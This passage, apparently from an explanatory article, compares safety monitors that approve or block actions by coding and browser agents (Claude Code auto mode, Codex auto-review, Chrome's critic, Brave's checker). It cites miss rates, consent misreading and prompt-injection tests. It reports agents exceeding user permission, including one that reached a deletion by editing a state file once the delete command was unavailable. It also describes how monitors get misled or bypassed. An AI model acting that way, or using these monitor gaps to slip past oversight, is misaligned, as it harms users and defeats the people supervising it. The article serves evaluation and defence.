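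Here the classifier had the relevant part of the transcript and misinterpreted it. A classifier that never read the user's messages couldn't have made this mistake, which may be why the version with only tool calls missed so little. But that version also couldn't have recognised that a user had asked for a force-push by name. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

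The current rules require more explicit consent. A message must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. According to Anthropic, "you can force-push" does not authorize anything, and an approval normally covers only one action.

For the most serious category, which includes sending secrets to outsiders, Anthropic has since instructed the classifier to block the action whatever the user says. This in effect hides the prompt for those actions only, so misread consent shouldn't matter there. A user who really wants the transfer has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier still receives the user's message, so the protection depends on it following the instruction. Withholding the message in software would remove that dependence.

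### Permission that nobody wrote down

Anthropic warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 128 deliberately vague requests for tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission. It also blocked 31.9% of the acceptable actions that reached the classifier.

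The difference from 17% mostly reflects the choice of tasks, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. Part of it comes from actions the classifier never received. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. When the usual command for deleting files wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. Among the actions it did review, the classifier still missed 70.3%.

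Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same 128 tasks to test three products with different views. OpenAI's Codex shows its monitor shortened tool results, while Claude Code and Qwen Code withhold them:

| Product | Monitor reads tool results | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
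| Claude Code | No | 13 of 24 | 19 of 52 |
| Codex | Yes | 78 of 84 | 12 of 116 |
| Qwen Code | No | 28 of 35 | 15 of 49 |

This doesn't show that reading tool results is harmful, because each monitor judged its own product's agent and used a different model. None of the three blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

This is mainly because 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files from a project without saying that it should leave colleagues' files alone. The monitor could not have seen an unwritten rule, whichever parts of the transcript it was shown.

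Yang and colleagues then ran a controlled comparison. They gave the same actions to nine models, with and without a sentence stating the missing rule, and varied how much else the models could read. These are the average miss rates:

| What the monitor read | Original request | Request with the rule added |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus tool results | 62% | 2% |
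| The same, plus each target's current owner and status | 59% | 1% |

Adding the rule also lowered false positives from 25% to 9% when the monitor read only messages and tool calls. Extra information about the targets reduced misses only when the monitor also had the rule. The fact that a job belongs to a colleague doesn't help a monitor that hasn't been told whether colleagues' jobs are off limits.

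Once the monitor had the rule, it needed the tool results to apply it. For cancelled jobs, where the command often contains only a number, the monitors missed 60% of unauthorised actions without the tool results and 4% with them. These figures measure the loss that Anthropic described with job abc123. The loss is large for that kind of task but small on average, because most other commands name what they affect.

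The averages hide differences between models. With the original requests, reading the tool results and the targets' details lowered Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate from 80% to 56% but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 36% to 53%. Anthropic's finding that more text made detection worse may not hold for every model. Yang and colleagues put no injections in the tool results, so they measured what a monitor loses when a designer hides those results, but not how much hiding them protects it from injections.

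A monitor can also approve an unauthorised action without misreading consent. Even with the rule stated, Codex's monitor rated 76 of 84 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of those 76. In nearly all 16 cases, it had noted that the action was reversible or limited in scale.

Stating the rule helped the agents even more than it helped the monitors. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules included, none proposed an unauthorised action. But the researchers took the rules from the benchmark's answers, and real users may not think of every rule in advance.

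### Facts from a trusted source

A designer can also restore some of the missing information without showing the monitor the text it came from. Before Claude Code runs a command that could discard unsaved work, its software now checks the repository and reports to the classifier whether any such work exists. An attacker who plants instructions in a file can't use this report to pass them to the classifier, because the report covers only the state of the work.

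Anthropic added this kind of context after a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the changes lowered the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic also gave the classifier new rules about handling data, so the added context may not account for all the improvement.

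### Auto mode compared with human approval

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans, and it has since done the same on every plan. To justify the change, it compared the classifier with people. A research company hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command.

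The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and it would have allowed only six that a tester rejected. The testers' rejection rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The result is strong evidence that people approve requests without reading them. It is weaker evidence about the hardest part of the classifier's job, because the commands were obviously dangerous, while the difficult cases depend on what the user agreed to. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic gave no false positive rate for auto mode in this experiment.

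Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, perhaps according to how risky the work was. And if the safety systems flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, that mode's percentage would be lower even if it prevented no more harm than manual approval.

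### Injection with and without the tool results

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to try 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With auto mode switched off, the attacks still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models. The agents themselves resisted nearly every attack, leaving the classifier almost nothing to stop, so the test can't show how much protection comes from hiding the tool results.

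Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about injection, asked for more independent confirmation. Crosley (2026) writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported attacks later that month on Claude Code in auto mode that worked in three or four of every five runs. Rehberger cautioned that his samples were too small to give a general success rate. Still, his results show that the 0 out of 720 figure applies to a particular set of attacks, which the testers had developed against an older model.

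Codex's monitor reads the text that auto mode hides from its monitor. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the monitor's input as the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results, leaving out only the agent's hidden reasoning. The monitor can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this OpenAI monitor caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic injection cases in three serious categories. It approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. These figures resemble Anthropic's, but the two companies used different test sets, so comparing them doesn't show which view of the transcript is better. The paper also reports that testers sometimes misled the monitor into approving commands.

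In the Trajectory Labs test, injections succeeded 19.03% of the time against Codex without its monitor and 5.83% with it. A monitor can evidently stop many injections even when it may read the injected text. No one has tested whether it would have stopped more if it could not see the tool results. OpenAI released a new version of the monitor shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### Monitors for browser agents

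A browser agent reads untrusted text on almost every page it visits, which strengthens the case for hiding that text from its monitor. In December 2025, Google announced the User Alignment Critic, a monitor for the agent in its Chrome browser. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) explains that after the agent plans an action, the critic checks whether it serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. If the critic rejects the action, the agent has to plan again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

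Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context but argues that it also has a simpler job, since it only approves or rejects. How much the critic loses depends on which metadata it sees, and Google doesn't list them. If a user asked for a blue T-shirt under $20 and the critic saw only that the agent wanted to add an item to the basket, it couldn't check the colour or the price. Chrome has other safeguards for such cases, including asking the user to confirm before a purchase.

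Google generates malicious websites to test these defences, but Parker gives no success rates. Berschadski (2026) describes the critic again eight months later in *Future Mode Part 2*, also without figures. The design shows that Google considers the narrow view practical, but there are no public figures on how many attacks it stops or how many legitimate actions it blocks.

The browser company Brave shows its own agent's monitor slightly more of the transcript. This "alignment checker" reads the system prompt, the user's request and the agent's response, but not the web page. If the response doesn't match the request, the browser warns the user and asks for permission.

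Brave acknowledges that a hostile page can still attack the checker by influencing the agent's response, which is a relayed injection. Auto mode leaves less room for this because it removes the agent's prose, although a command can still contain words the agent copied from a web page. Chrome's metadata may leave even less room. But removing details to keep injections out can also remove information the monitor needs, such as the price of the T-shirt or the owner of job abc123.
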